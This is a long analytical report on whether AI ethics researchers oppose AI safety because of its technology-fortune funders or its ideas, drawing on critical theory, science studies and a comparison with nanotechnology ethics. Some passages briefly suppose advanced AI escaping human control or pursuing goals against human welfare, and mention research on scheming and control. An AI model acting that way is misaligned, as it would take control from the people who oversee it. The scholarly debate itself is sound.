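# Why AI ethics researchers turned against AI safety: its funders or its ideas

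## The two fields and the two explanations of their quarrel

AI ethics and AI safety are fields of research on how artificial intelligence can harm people. AI ethics deals with the harms that AI systems and the firms behind them cause now, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour. AI safety deals with keeping advanced AI under human control and preventing catastrophe, including human extinction. Some prominent AI ethics researchers deny that AI safety is a legitimate field. They object both to its ideas and to the technology founders and investors who pay for much of it, so it takes some work to find out which objection caused the break.

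### What each field studies

A typical question in AI ethics is whether an algorithm that selects patients for extra care passes over Black patients who need it. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) trace the field partly to a study that found this pattern in a deployed health algorithm. A typical question in AI safety is how people can check the work of a system that is better at the task than they are. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2026) connect it to an older philosophical worry about supervising a machine far more intelligent than any human.

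The two fields have different origins. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, trace AI ethics to research on algorithmic bias, to critical theory (which examines ideas together with the power relations they serve) and to science and technology studies (STS, the study of how social interests and institutions shape science). They trace AI safety to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory. But many of its current members joined out of concern about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

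Silva and Oduro used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. Fairness and discrimination made up 42% of the ethics papers. Among the safety papers, 72% dealt with interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training (training a model to behave as people want). Twenty-eight dealt with scheming, biological risk, dangerous capabilities or control, which are closer to the field's public reputation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that safety researchers often publish preprints and blog posts instead of conference papers, so that is probably an undercount. Even so, much of AI safety is engineering on existing models, and a critic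 who calls the field speculative is describing its purpose more than its daily work.

The scope of AI safety is disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a simple definition on which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. That definition would include most of AI ethics, but they argue that it fits poorly with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

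Much of AI safety's money and many of its people came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Longtermism, an offshoot of the movement, is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Longtermists argue that people in the far future count as much as people alive today and could vastly outnumber them, and that some present choices affect whether those future people will live at all. They therefore rank preventing extinction among the highest priorities, because extinction would prevent all those lives.

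But people can worry about AI without accepting longtermism. Häggström (2024), a mathematician who works mostly on the safety side, argues in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that it is enough that AI might kill people alive today within a matter of years. He now plays down longtermism in public debate. Refuting longtermism would therefore remove one motive for AI safety but not this one.

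### Disagreement and hostility

Hostility means treating the other field as illegitimate or harmful, and plenty of sharp criticism doesn't do that. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) called the prevailing technical agenda of AI safety inadequate to the critical questions. This is only disagreement, because someone who calls an agenda inadequate can still want a better one.

The linguist Emily Bender went further in a July 2023 post, which OODA Loop excerpted. She rejected talk of a "schism" between the fields because the word implies that they were once a whole. The fields' separate origins give that historical claim some support. But she also described one side as voicing fears "inspired by fantasies" and the other as addressing actual harms, which would leave AI safety with little to study.

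Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found "radical confrontation", their term for active efforts to discredit or delegitimise the other side, in only 32 of some 3,500 papers. Separation is far more common. In Roytburg and Miller's network of co-authors, 83.1% of collaborations stay inside one field, but people can ignore one another without any ill will. Häggström had expected both fields to tell each other to be quiet, but found that these calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics side.

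### Three complaints about money

One complaint is about who funds AI safety. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru made it in WIRED's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), where she named Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Sam Bankman-Fried among the billionaires behind the field and wrote that "research priorities follow the funding". She was alleging capture, meaning a funder's influence over which questions a field asks and which answers it can give. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes the editors of a journal issue on AI and power, who make a similar charge about computer science as a whole. In their view, the "power, wealth, and ideology" of a few industrialists limit what the field can publish. Critics usually present wealth and ideology together, as that phrase does.

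A different complaint is about what funders gain. Bristow and colleagues list several ways in which talk of existential risk benefits technology companies. It makes their products sound powerful, which helps them attract investors and recruits. It can lead to rules that burden smaller competitors, and it draws attention away from copyright and surveillance. An academic who warns of extinction in good faith, with no industry money, may still be helping these companies.

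Another objection is that the money draws resources away from others. In what Roytburg and Miller call the Distraction Argument, talent, funding and attention are finite, so what goes to remote catastrophes does not go to people whom AI is already harming. Whether ethics loses resources depends on how much the total pool grows. Häggström imagines safety and ethics as neighbouring fields that share a pool of resources. If safety gains *s* while the pool grows by *p*, ethics changes by *p* − *s*. With a fixed pool, *p* is zero and ethics loses everything that safety gains. If alarm about extinction makes people care more about AI in general, *p* can exceed *s* and both fields grow.

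The complaint about distraction is more about competition for resources than about funders, so it is a separate explanation of the quarrel. Ethics researchers would have lost just as much if a national research council had paid for the same safety research out of a fixed budget.

### Three objections to ideas

Critics say the risk is speculative. Meredith Whittaker, whom Häggström quotes, called it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Bristow and colleagues report more specific criticisms, namely that safety researchers do not explain how AI would kill everyone and that they assign probabilities to catastrophes without evidence.

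Häggström replies that a machine much better than humans at whatever it takes to gain power is possible, since evolution produced human intelligence and is unlikely to have hit the maximum. He adds that people may build one fairly soon, and that unless they get its goals right, it may pursue goals that conflict with human welfare. He grants that none of this is certain, but argues that uncertainty is a poor reason to assume there is no danger. The main disagreement is over how likely uncontrollable AI is, which Bristow and colleagues regard as arguably a root difference between the camps.

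The objection to general intelligence is more fundamental. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the proposed ability of a machine to do most or all intellectual tasks humans can. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that even the broader term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies, existing or near. A speculative risk might turn out to be real, but if a concept refers to nothing, there is no date or probability of its arrival to estimate. A person can therefore reject the concept of AGI and still fear powerful machines, or accept the concept and think the danger remote.

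The remaining objection is that AI safety neglects present harms. In Silva and Oduro's sample, 11% of safety abstracts mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. These figures cover only abstracts, and work on a model's internals could protect people without mentioning them. The objection reflects a moral difference that would remain even if AI safety had different funders. Bristow and colleagues describe safety's values as mainly utilitarian, aimed at the greatest number of people, including future generations. They describe ethics as giving priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens.

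### What opened the rift and what made it bitter

The disagreement between the fields and the hostility between them may have separate causes. Different estimates of the danger, or different views of whom to help first, could have divided the fields without making them hostile. Other things can turn a disagreement into a feud. Bristow and colleagues report complaints that safety advocates dismissed ethics concerns as "pet issues", and that companies penalised people for raising those concerns and later invested in the safety camp's concerns. TIME reports that Gebru lost her post as co-lead of Google's ethical-AI team in 2020, after she refused to take her name off a paper about language models. Gebru says that Google fired her, while Google says that she resigned.

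An experience like that can embitter someone without changing their view of extinction. So if hostility rose when large donations arrived, the donations may have made the quarrel worse, but the two fields might still have disagreed without them.

### Why funder and idea are hard to separate

It is hard to tell whether critics object to AI safety's funders or its ideas, because the funders rarely change while the ideas stay the same. Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe a community whose founding ideas come from effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk, and where large donations spread those ideas through forums, career advice and prizes. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. Someone who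 first encountered AI safety in 2022 therefore encountered its funding and its ideas together.

This is a confounding problem, because the two possible causes, money and ideas, vary together. The ideas may have attracted the donors, since a rich person who believes that AI could end humanity has an obvious reason to fund research on that risk. The donors may have shaped the ideas by rewarding some questions over others. Or both may have a common cause, such as a technology industry that values intelligence highly and supplies both donors and researchers. That last possibility is a guess, but the association between money and ideas does not rule it out.

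Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the fear of losing control to a 1960 essay by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned of machines coming to dominate people. The present donors therefore did not invent the worry, though they may have influenced the form it took. A book chapter on the donors, *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, describes their efforts as unusually focused on technical rather than social issues. The donors may have preferred technical work, or the computer scientists who applied for grants may have.

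Because funding and ideas are confounded, the claim that the rift would have opened "under any funding" can be read two ways. In the first, only the donors change. A public science agency pays for the same papers about extinction and AGI, and the question is whether the ethics critics would still call the work illegitimate. In the second, different donors fund the field from the start and influence how its ideas develop. A civil-rights foundation might have built a field closer to the broad one described by Harding and Kirk-Giannini's simple definition, which includes discrimination.

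The answer can depend on the reading. If the critics object mainly to the ideas, the rift would still have opened on the first reading, but on the second it might not have, because those ideas might never have taken hold. The second reading is also much harder to test. Even the link between type of funder and type of idea is loose. Silva and Oduro find that most AI developers' safety frameworks have no trigger for discrimination, but that Nvidia's and Cohere's do cover it. And because the claim is about "any" funder, it is false if the fields would not have quarrelled under even one plausible donor.

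### The four-case table

Two kinds of funder and two kinds of subject combine to give four cases, and each explanation predicts in which of them critics will be hostile to the research. "Other money" means governments, universities and foundations not funded by a technology fortune.

| Who pays | Subject of the research | If only funders matter | If only ideas matter | If hostility needs both | What happened |
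|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology money | Speculative future risk | Hostile | Hostile | Hostile | |
| Technology money | Present harm | Hostile | Not hostile | Not hostile | |
| Other money | Speculative future risk | Not hostile | Hostile | Not hostile | |
| Other money | Present harm | Not hostile | Not hostile | Not hostile | |

AI safety as it actually developed belongs in the top row, where all three explanations predict the same thing, so only evidence from the other rows can help decide between them. The middle rows separate the effect of funding from the effect of ideas. If critics attack publicly funded speculation as fiercely as they attack AI safety, technology money is not necessary for hostility. If they accept technology money for research on present harm, that money is not sufficient for hostility. Hostility in both middle rows would suggest that either cause is enough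 without the other. Hostility in the bottom row would suggest another cause, such as competition for grants.

The last column stays empty until the report covers the historical cases. It will count only hostility to the research, since an ethics researcher can denounce a company and still respect colleagues who work there. Cases from before AI ethics was a field can only show how scholars with similar training reacted. The cases also differ in period, scale and politics, so the comparison is much weaker than an experiment. The table tests the objections about speculation and neglect better than the objection about AGI, because a company can pursue general intelligence as a product without anyone studying a future risk.

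### What would count as evidence

Timing is the most straightforward evidence. If critics rejected AI safety's ideas while the field was still poor, money did not start the quarrel. Their silence in that period would be weaker evidence that money did start it, because a small, poor field attracts few critics of any kind, and they might not have noticed it. Cases where critics could object to the funder but not the idea, or to the idea but not the funder, are stronger evidence because they fill the middle rows of the table. How ethics researchers treated their own sponsors also matters. A researcher who took a technology company's salary and thought the work legitimate cannot have believed that such money discredits whatever it pays for. She may have changed her mind later, so the dates matter here too.

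Stated reasons are the most plentiful evidence, but they cannot settle the cause on their own. They show what someone considers a good argument, but not what that person would have thought if the donors had been different. Gebru's WIRED essay focuses on donors. Yet in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she explained how a later paper came about and said that her interest was primarily in "the eugenics angle of the whole AGI movement". The two statements are compatible, because a person can have several objections, each strong enough alone, and choose between them according to the occasion. The WIRED essay came out just after the collapse of Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, when readers already had his money in mind.

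Guessing at hidden motives is no better. Häggström finds the ethics critics' arguments against existential risk so weak that he looks for psychological causes, including a habit of mocking science fiction and a political tendency to see every problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups. He calls this the most speculative part of his essay. Some critics guess at the other side's motives too, suggesting that people raise existential risk to distract from real issues. Either guess could be right, but showing that would take evidence from outside the argument, such as how a critic reacts to a change of donor.

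## Science studies and critical theory before 2014

Ethics researchers inherited many of their arguments against AI safety from people who wrote before that field had wealthy donors. These writers worked in critical theory, science and technology studies, and AI laboratories, and they criticised science, technology and AI in general. Their objections cannot have started with AI safety's later funding. But several of them also taught readers to ask who pays for an idea and who gains from it, which makes it harder to separate objections to a funder from objections to an idea.

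### Horkheimer on the interests behind theory

Max Horkheimer was a leading philosopher of the Frankfurt School, the circle that founded critical theory. His writings of the 1930s largely set the school's approach to knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer*. The key essay appeared in German as *Traditionelle und kritische Theorie* (1937) and in English as *Traditional and Critical Theory* (1972).

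Horkheimer used "traditional theory" to mean a system of propositions that scientists derive from a few basic ones and check against the facts. Scientists who think this way treat the origin of the facts and the uses of the theory as outside the theory. Horkheimer objected that logic alone does not decide which questions people ask or which theories they adopt. For example, sixteenth-century writers hardly mentioned Copernicus's astronomy, yet it became a revolutionary force in the seventeenth century. It was simpler than the old system, but Horkheimer thought that people's new preference for simplicity also needed a social explanation.

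For Horkheimer, a scientist's motives matter little. Whether he believes in knowledge for its own sake or in useful knowledge, his work plays the same part, because "the scholar and his science are incorporated into the apparatus of society". The later complaint that talk of extinction serves technology companies has the same form, since it can be true even if everyone involved is sincere. Horkheimer wrote little about money, though he remarked that interest in theory had waned except where it served specialised purposes, especially war and the industry that supports it. The powers he had in mind were leaders of states and large businesses.

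Max Horkheimer defined critical theory as a theory of society itself. Critical theorists, in his account, do not aim to remove individual abuses, because they regard these as necessary results of how society is organised. They also distrust words such as "useful" and "productive" as people currently apply them. A researcher trained in this way may not welcome a safer product from a company whose power she opposes, and may even hold the improvement against the research that produced it. Her disagreement can therefore become hostility regardless of who funds the research.

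Horkheimer thought people should develop ordinary science as fully as possible, because they will always have to deal with nature. He also did not object to thinking about a distant future. His own theory aimed at a community of free people, and he admitted that no example of it existed. The objection that AI safety is speculative therefore owes little to him.

### Power in machines and in points of view

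The political theorist Langdon Winner made a similar argument about technology in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). He wrote that people can judge machines for how they "embody specific forms of power and authority", as well as for their efficiency and side effects. One of his examples was a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. The machine suited large growers who could afford it, so many small growers went out of business and many farmworkers lost their jobs. Winner thought this happened because research, invention and profit reinforced one another, not because anyone had plotted it.

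Winner anticipated the complaint that AI safety researchers treat political questions as technical ones. His example of the harvester also weakens the idea that public money would have satisfied AI safety's critics. The harvester's opponents cared about who paid for it, but they sued the public university that developed it for spending public money on research that benefited a few private interests.

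In *Situated Knowledges* (1988), the feminist historian of science Donna Haraway attacked what she called "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". She argued that every observer sees from a particular place and with particular equipment, and that this applies to satellites and microscopes as much as to eyes. Someone who claims to see from nowhere hides that place, so nobody can hold them to account for what they claim to see.

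Haraway's argument anticipates an objection to longtermism. Longtermists who add up the welfare of all present and future people, and rank today's problems by the total, seem to be doing what she described. A critic who has read her will ask who is doing the adding, and whose suffering looks small from that person's position. The longtermist could answer that counting everyone equally is a way to correct for one's own position. This dispute is about ethics, so changing donors would not end it.

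Haraway did discuss money, but she was summarising a view that she found tempting and then rejected. Strong social constructionists, who treat scientific claims as moves in a struggle for power, see no reason to be cowed by scientists, because "they and their patrons have stakes in throwing sand in our eyes". Haraway thought this view left feminists with nothing to say about the real world. She wrote that showing bias in science "proved too easy anyhow", and she wanted better accounts of the world, which suspicion of patrons could not supply.

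Donna Haraway did not oppose speculation, and wrote that science "has been utopian and visionary from the start". The main academic argument against speculative ethics came later, from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's criticism of research on nanotechnology.

### What computers cannot do, and what they should not do

The objection to general intelligence can be traced more directly to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In a 1965 report he compared AI to alchemy, and he expanded the argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI researchers assumed that intelligence consists of applying rules to explicit facts. Dreyfus replied that skilled people rely mostly on their bodies and on a feel for the situation. A programmer might try to write that background down as facts, but each fact needs context to determine when it is relevant, and that context needs further context.

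Whether this argument is sound does not depend on who pays for AI. The RAND Corporation, a think tank whose main client was the US Air Force, had paid for the 1965 report, so here military money supported the criticism too. But Dreyfus was attacking programs built from explicit rules. Systems that learn from examples do not need anyone to write the background down, so a critic would have to extend his argument to use it against them.

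Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, objected on moral grounds to giving computers certain tasks. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a chatbot that used simple rules to turn a person's statements back into questions, as a psychotherapist might. Bender recounts that Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw the rules to realise that the program understood nothing. Instead, his secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it, and psychologists talked of using it to make therapy more widely available. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, but concluded that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

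Dreyfus's argument would fail if a machine had the abilities he said it couldn't have. Weizenbaum's could still hold, because he objected to people handing over their judgment. He anticipated the ethics researchers who point to courts and welfare offices that already use automated decisions. But a safety researcher could also accept his sentence about wisdom, since keeping people in charge of important decisions is close to that field's purpose.

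Military and intelligence contracts paid for most early AI research, as Bender notes, and MIT received a large share. In his book, Weizenbaum also asked why the US Defense Department was supporting work on speech recognition, and reported the answer that the navy hoped to control ships by voice. He thought such machines would also make it easier to listen in on telephone calls. So he treated the funder as a clue to the research's purpose, though his argument about wisdom does not depend on who funded the work.

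### Critics inside the laboratory

For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at a Xerox research centre, watched people use a photocopier with a computerised help system. Its designers had assumed that users follow a plan, and the system matched each action to a step in that plan. But it could detect only a few things, such as which buttons people pressed. When users improvised, the system misinterpreted their actions, and neither the users nor the system had a good way to find out what had gone wrong. Suchman concluded that people use plans as a resource and work out what to do from their circumstances.

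Later critics could use this against the idea that intelligence is a general capacity that engineers can build into a machine apart from any situation. A technology company paid for Suchman's study of its own kind of product, yet ethics researchers still respect her work. Bender, for instance, cites a later paper by Suchman on how the US military uses algorithms to choose targets. This hints that such critics don't reject all work that companies pay for, but it is only one case, from before AI ethics existed.

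The fullest account of funding comes from Philip Agre, who took his doctorate at MIT's AI laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, Agre (1997) argued that AI researchers and military officers shared a picture of the world as one large technical system with people as its components. In his view, AI's founders did not shape their work to please the Pentagon, but their field was not independent either. Because the two groups already agreed on so much, the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, and other military funders paid for the work for over twenty years with little detailed oversight. Broad topics such as vision and planning let researchers feel free and helped officials explain how the work fitted the military's plans.

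This is a real case of one cause shaping both a field's funding and its ideas. The same may also be true of AI safety, though Agre did not write about that field. When donors and researchers already agree, a critic will find no instructions from the donor. The money may still have made a difference, even if a researcher truthfully reports that nobody told her what to do.

Agre's own case complicates the charge of capture, because money intended for military research helped to pay for the education of a critic of military-funded AI. It came from a foundation endowed by the car-rental magnate John Hertz, which funded the first five years of Agre's graduate education. Scientists from a nuclear-weapons laboratory largely ran the fellowship programme, and fellows had to attend lunchtime speeches by Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb. But the foundation knowingly supported students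 who opposed militarism. Agre spent months of his funded time reading philosophy and literary theory, and he credits Dreyfus and Suchman with starting him on this reading.

Agre called the result critical technical practice. Mateas (2003), in *Reflective HCI Workshop*, defines it as technical work whose practitioners question its philosophical and cultural foundations and use those questions to find new technical possibilities. Agre thought it would require a "split identity", with one foot in design and the other in critique. Masis (2025), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, places the proposal between AI, philosophy and critical theory.

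It was based on Agre's belief that computer systems are "mathematized philosophical systems", a phrase that Masis quotes. In *Computation and Human Experience*, for example, Agre argued that the founders of computational psychology reworked Descartes's theory of mind and added the claim that the mind is itself mathematical. Their successors could inherit this claim without noticing that it was philosophical. Agre's argument anticipates the objection to general intelligence, but he wanted to reform AI, and his criticism was disagreement in the ordinary sense.

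Agre thought criticism like his causes bad feeling because AI researchers rarely learn something social scientists take for granted, that habits of speech and work can sustain an ideology without anyone intending it. The researchers therefore hear an account of the social role of their work as an accusation of bad faith. A safety researcher who hears that billionaires shape her field may likewise think the critic is calling her corrupt. Sometimes the critic is, but she could think so even when the critic isn't, whoever sponsors the field.

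### California and the disembodied mind

Two works from the 1990s come closer to the later attack on AI safety. In "The Californian Ideology" (1995), the British media theorists Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron described an ideology that combined the hopes of San Francisco's counterculture with Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for free markets. Its believers expected computer networks to set everyone free and saw government as an obstacle. Barbrook and Cameron answered that government had paid for much of the computer industry's development, largely out of defence budgets, and that the Californians overlooked the poverty and racial division around them.

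Barbrook and Cameron objected to what rich technologists believed and whom they neglected, and the two complaints were hard to separate. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres later made a more elaborate argument of this kind in their TESCREAL paper. But Barbrook and Cameron held that public money had built the industry and that entrepreneurs then adopted an ideology that hid how much they owed to it, so they did not regard technology money as the original source of the problem.

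The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles concentrated on ideas. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), she asked how anyone had come to find plausible the roboticist Hans Moravec's proposal that a human mind could move into a computer. She traced the idea to the Macy conferences, a series of meetings on cybernetics after the Second World War, where researchers treated information as a pattern that stays the same whatever carries it. Hayles argued that information always needs something physical to carry it, and that human thought depends on the human body.

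Her argument bears on general intelligence and on longtermist hopes for vast numbers of digital people, who would count heavily in longtermist calculations if they could exist. A private foundation sponsored the Macy conferences, but her reasoning does not depend on that. Of all these works, hers and Dreyfus's are the clearest examples of objections to ideas that would hold no matter who the funder was.

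### How the arguments reached AI ethics

Several well-known ethics researchers cite this literature. Kate Crawford, in *Atlas of AI* (2021), draws on Dreyfus and Weizenbaum to dispute the belief that intelligence exists apart from bodies and societies. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin wrote in 2019 of a "new Jim Code", which Bender explains as systems that encode racism while appearing objective. This idea is close to Winner's thesis, but applied to software instead of machinery.

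Haraway's influence is the easiest to trace. Bender borrows the phrase "view from nowhere" for the false impression of objectivity that language models give because companies train them on so much data. Bender used it again in the lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026) to criticize computer scientists who place their expertise above every other subject. The lecture also quotes the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, who wrote in 2021 that data scientists mistake the dominant view for the "God's eye view".

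Bender cites another study by Birhane and colleagues, from 2022, which found that generalisation was the second most common value in influential machine-learning papers. Bender thinks the pursuit of a machine that learns as flexibly as people do leads to bad science, because researchers accept large datasets as evidence of general ability. She thinks it also leads to harm, because someone who wants a machine to learn everything has to treat all human experience as data. Bender is objecting to an idea, but Birhane and colleagues also examined the papers' ties to technology companies, treating values and money as parts of one subject, as Horkheimer would have.

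Rosalie Waelen made the connection explicit in "Why AI Ethics Is a Critical Theory" (2022). She argued that the principles common in ethics guidelines, such as privacy and transparency, are all fundamentally concerns about power and human autonomy. Since AI ethicists also want to change the power relations they describe, she concluded that their field has the structure of a critical theory. Her argument identifies what the principles have in common, but it does not show that the people who wrote them had read Horkheimer, and a lawyer may defend privacy for quite different reasons.

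Citations are limited evidence because authors sometimes find a philosophical precedent after reaching a conclusion. Both of Bender's texts date from 2026, well after the quarrel began. The works by Benjamin and Crawford, and Birhane's from 2021, are better evidence because they came out before Gebru's 2022 essay on effective altruism. These writers had ways of criticising claims to universal knowledge before AI safety's donors became a prominent target.

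### When the funder is part of the idea

Suppose a developer and a consumer-protection agency each pay for the same paper on how to make a language model follow instructions. The method would work equally well for both, but the developer might use it to make the model serve the company, and the agency might use it to make the model obey the law. On the traditional view, these are two uses of one idea. A follower of Horkheimer would say that the use is part of what the research is, so a change of funder may also change the idea.

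If so, the two explanations of the rift partly merge. New donors would give AI safety research a different role, so it is unclear what it would mean to change the donors and keep everything else the same. A critic who discusses the billionaires and their beliefs without saying which she objects to may think she is describing one thing.

The objections to AI safety's funders and to its ideas overlap only partly, however. Funding can affect which questions researchers ask and who uses the answers, but not whether a machine could escape human control. When Gebru wrote that research priorities follow the funding, she was talking about the choice of questions, where the funder and the idea are hard to separate. Bender's claim that "artificial intelligence" refers to no coherent set of technologies is different, because whether it is true doesn't depend on who funds the research.

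The four-case table contrasts technology money with other money, but the older critics were suspicious of many kinds of patron, including the military and a state university. Bender continues this suspicion in her lecture when she asks, "How and why does state and federal funding track private interests?" Someone who thinks that public money serves private interests may be hostile to publicly funded research partly because of its funder. Hostility to publicly funded speculation would therefore not quite show that the ideas alone were enough to provoke it.

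### The genetic fallacy and the standpoint reply

An obvious objection is that this reasoning commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by its source. For example, the claim that AI could kill everyone is not false just because a billionaire believes it.

Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" has been a marketing term since John McCarthy and three colleagues used it in a 1955 grant proposal. It tied together diverse problems, appealed to a funder and set their project apart from cybernetics. This explains why the term caught on but doesn't show whether it refers to anything. The astronomer Fred Hoyle named the Big Bang although he rejected the theory, and how the theory got its name tells us nothing about how the universe began. Bender also argues that people apply the label to unrelated systems for folding proteins, playing chess and producing text.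 This second argument does support her conclusion, and it doesn't depend on McCarthy's need for money.

But a claim's origin can be relevant evidence. Readers trust a drug trial less when the manufacturer ran it, because they cannot check every step themselves. Estimates of the probability of extinction are even harder to check and rest heavily on judgment. Readers can reasonably ask whether the people who make them would lose income or standing if they gave a lower figure. If so, readers might trust their estimates less, though this would not show that the danger is small.

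Standpoint theorists, who hold that people's social position affects what they can know, reply that the charge of a genetic fallacy assumes we can separate a claim from the person who made it and inspect it from no position at all. Haraway denied that anyone can do this. She saw good reason to trust views "from below" more than the views of the powerful, because people subject to power are more likely to notice what a supposedly neutral account leaves out. So a critic who asks who funds AI safety may be asking what its researchers are badly placed to see. For example, someone wrongly denied benefits by an algorithm might notice a danger that a well-paid engineer would miss.

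This is a good reason to ask about funders but a poor reason to dismiss the work they fund, and Haraway did not use it that way. She insisted that the standpoints of the oppressed are not "innocent" and need critical examination like any other. She also rejected relativism as another version of the god trick, because a relativist claims to stand everywhere equally. Horkheimer had similarly written that even the situation of the working class was "no guarantee of correct knowledge", and he criticised people who reduced critical theory to matching opinions with social positions.

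By these authors' standards, a critic of AI safety who has identified its donors must still examine its claims. She must also examine her own position, because Haraway made no exception for the interests of academics, whose fields compete for grants and attention too.

### Critics with other roots

Many AI ethics researchers came to the field without a background in science studies or critical theory. Much of the field comes from computer science, law and analytic philosophy, which works mainly by defining concepts and testing arguments. A computer scientist can expose a biased health algorithm by comparing its scores with patients' medical records. A lawyer can show that a hiring program violates anti-discrimination law. Neither needs a theory of how science serves power, and fairness research of this kind makes up a large part of the field.

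Even Bender does not fit neatly into this tradition. In her lecture, she says she did her doctoral training in syntax and sociolinguistics and then spent a long time building grammars in software. Her best-known technical objection comes from linguistics. In a 2020 paper, she and Alexander Koller argued that a language is a system of signs that pair form with meaning, while language models receive only the form. They imagined an intelligent octopus that could access only the form of people's messages, and concluded that it would learn patterns in that form and nothing more. Accepting or rejecting this argument requires no view about capitalism or the military. A year later, in the Stochastic Parrots paper, she, Gebru and others turned to the social harms of language models.

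A researcher with this background might reject the idea of general intelligence on technical grounds and only later take up the language of critical theory, perhaps because it explained how powerful people had treated her. Another might use critical theory throughout and still not object to AI safety. Agre read the same philosophers as many of the later critics and spent years trying to improve the field he criticised.

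## Speculative nanotechnology, a comparison under public funding, 2000 to 2012

Between 2000 and 2012, philosophers and STS scholars argued about whether ethicists were wasting their time on speculative nanotechnology. Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, and governments paid for much of the research. Their debate therefore gives some idea of how scholars react to speculation when technology founders are not its main sponsors.

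### Drexler's machines

The engineer Eric Drexler popularised nanotechnology in *Engines of Creation* (1986), where he described molecular machines that could build things atom by atom. The science writer Philip Ball explains that one such machine would achieve little, so Drexler proposed that the machines copy themselves. He designed them mostly out of carbon, which they could take from sugar, wood or people. If each machine copies itself every 1,000 seconds, one machine becomes about 69 billion in ten hours. Drexler warned that runaway copying could turn the world into "grey goo".

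Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the danger to a wide audience in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), an essay in Wired. He feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could all produce things that copy themselves, so that one accident or malicious person could do enormous harm. He proposed that scientists give up some lines of research.

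The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate who had urged Congress to fund nanotechnology, thought the molecular machines Drexler proposed were impossible. The two exchanged open letters in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Smalley argued that mechanical fingers made of atoms would be too thick and too sticky to put other atoms in place one by one. Drexler answered that his machines did not need such fingers and would guide reactive molecules into position much as living cells do. Smalley replied that the cell's machinery works in water, which limits what it can make. He ended by saying that Drexler and the people around him had "scared our children".

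King, Whitaker and Jones report in *Speculative Ethics* that Drexler came to wish he had never coined the term "grey goo", because the old fears were interfering with research. He also decided that nanoscale manufacturing did not need self-copying machines, so governments could ban them.

### Public money and a few private fortunes

Most public money for nanotechnology in the United States came through the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which President Clinton announced in 2000. Congress gave it several hundred million dollars in its first year and more than a billion a year by the middle of the decade. The European Union spent over a billion euros between 2002 and 2006 on a programme for nanotechnology, new materials and production methods.

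Governments also paid for research on the ethics of nanotechnology. A precedent was the Human Genome Project, which, according to King and colleagues, set aside 5% of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions. A 2003 US law required the nanotechnology programme to consider such questions, and its examples included artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity". The National Science Foundation then funded two university centres on nanotechnology and society. Speculation about superhuman machines was therefore an official subject of publicly funded research more than a decade before AI safety became well known.

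Some of the speculation came from governments, whose officials have their own reasons to promise a great deal when they have to justify a budget. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, quotes a 1999 US government brochure that moved from the claim that nanobiology would lengthen lives to the question of how many more people the Earth could sustain. He also quotes a 2002 report from the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce describing a future in which visual communication sometimes replaces speech.

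Private technology money played a smaller part. Drexler's Foresight Institute, a non-profit he co-founded in 1986, relied on members and donors. In 1997 the software entrepreneur James Von Ehr started a company, Zyvex, to build the kind of machine Drexler had described. At Oxford, the computing author and consultant James Martin endowed an institute that held a forum on human enhancement in 2006. Nordmann first presented his criticism at that forum and did not complain about where the money came from.

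### From "if" to "then"

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, mainly criticized ethicists who debated human enhancement, including immortality and machines that read thoughts. Molecular manufacturing was only one of his other examples. He considered it legitimate to say that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. He objected when a writer dropped the "if" and told anyone who doubted the research that they were complicit in murder. Nordmann called this foreshortening the conditional. The statement "if A, then B" gives no reason to believe B until someone shows that A is true.

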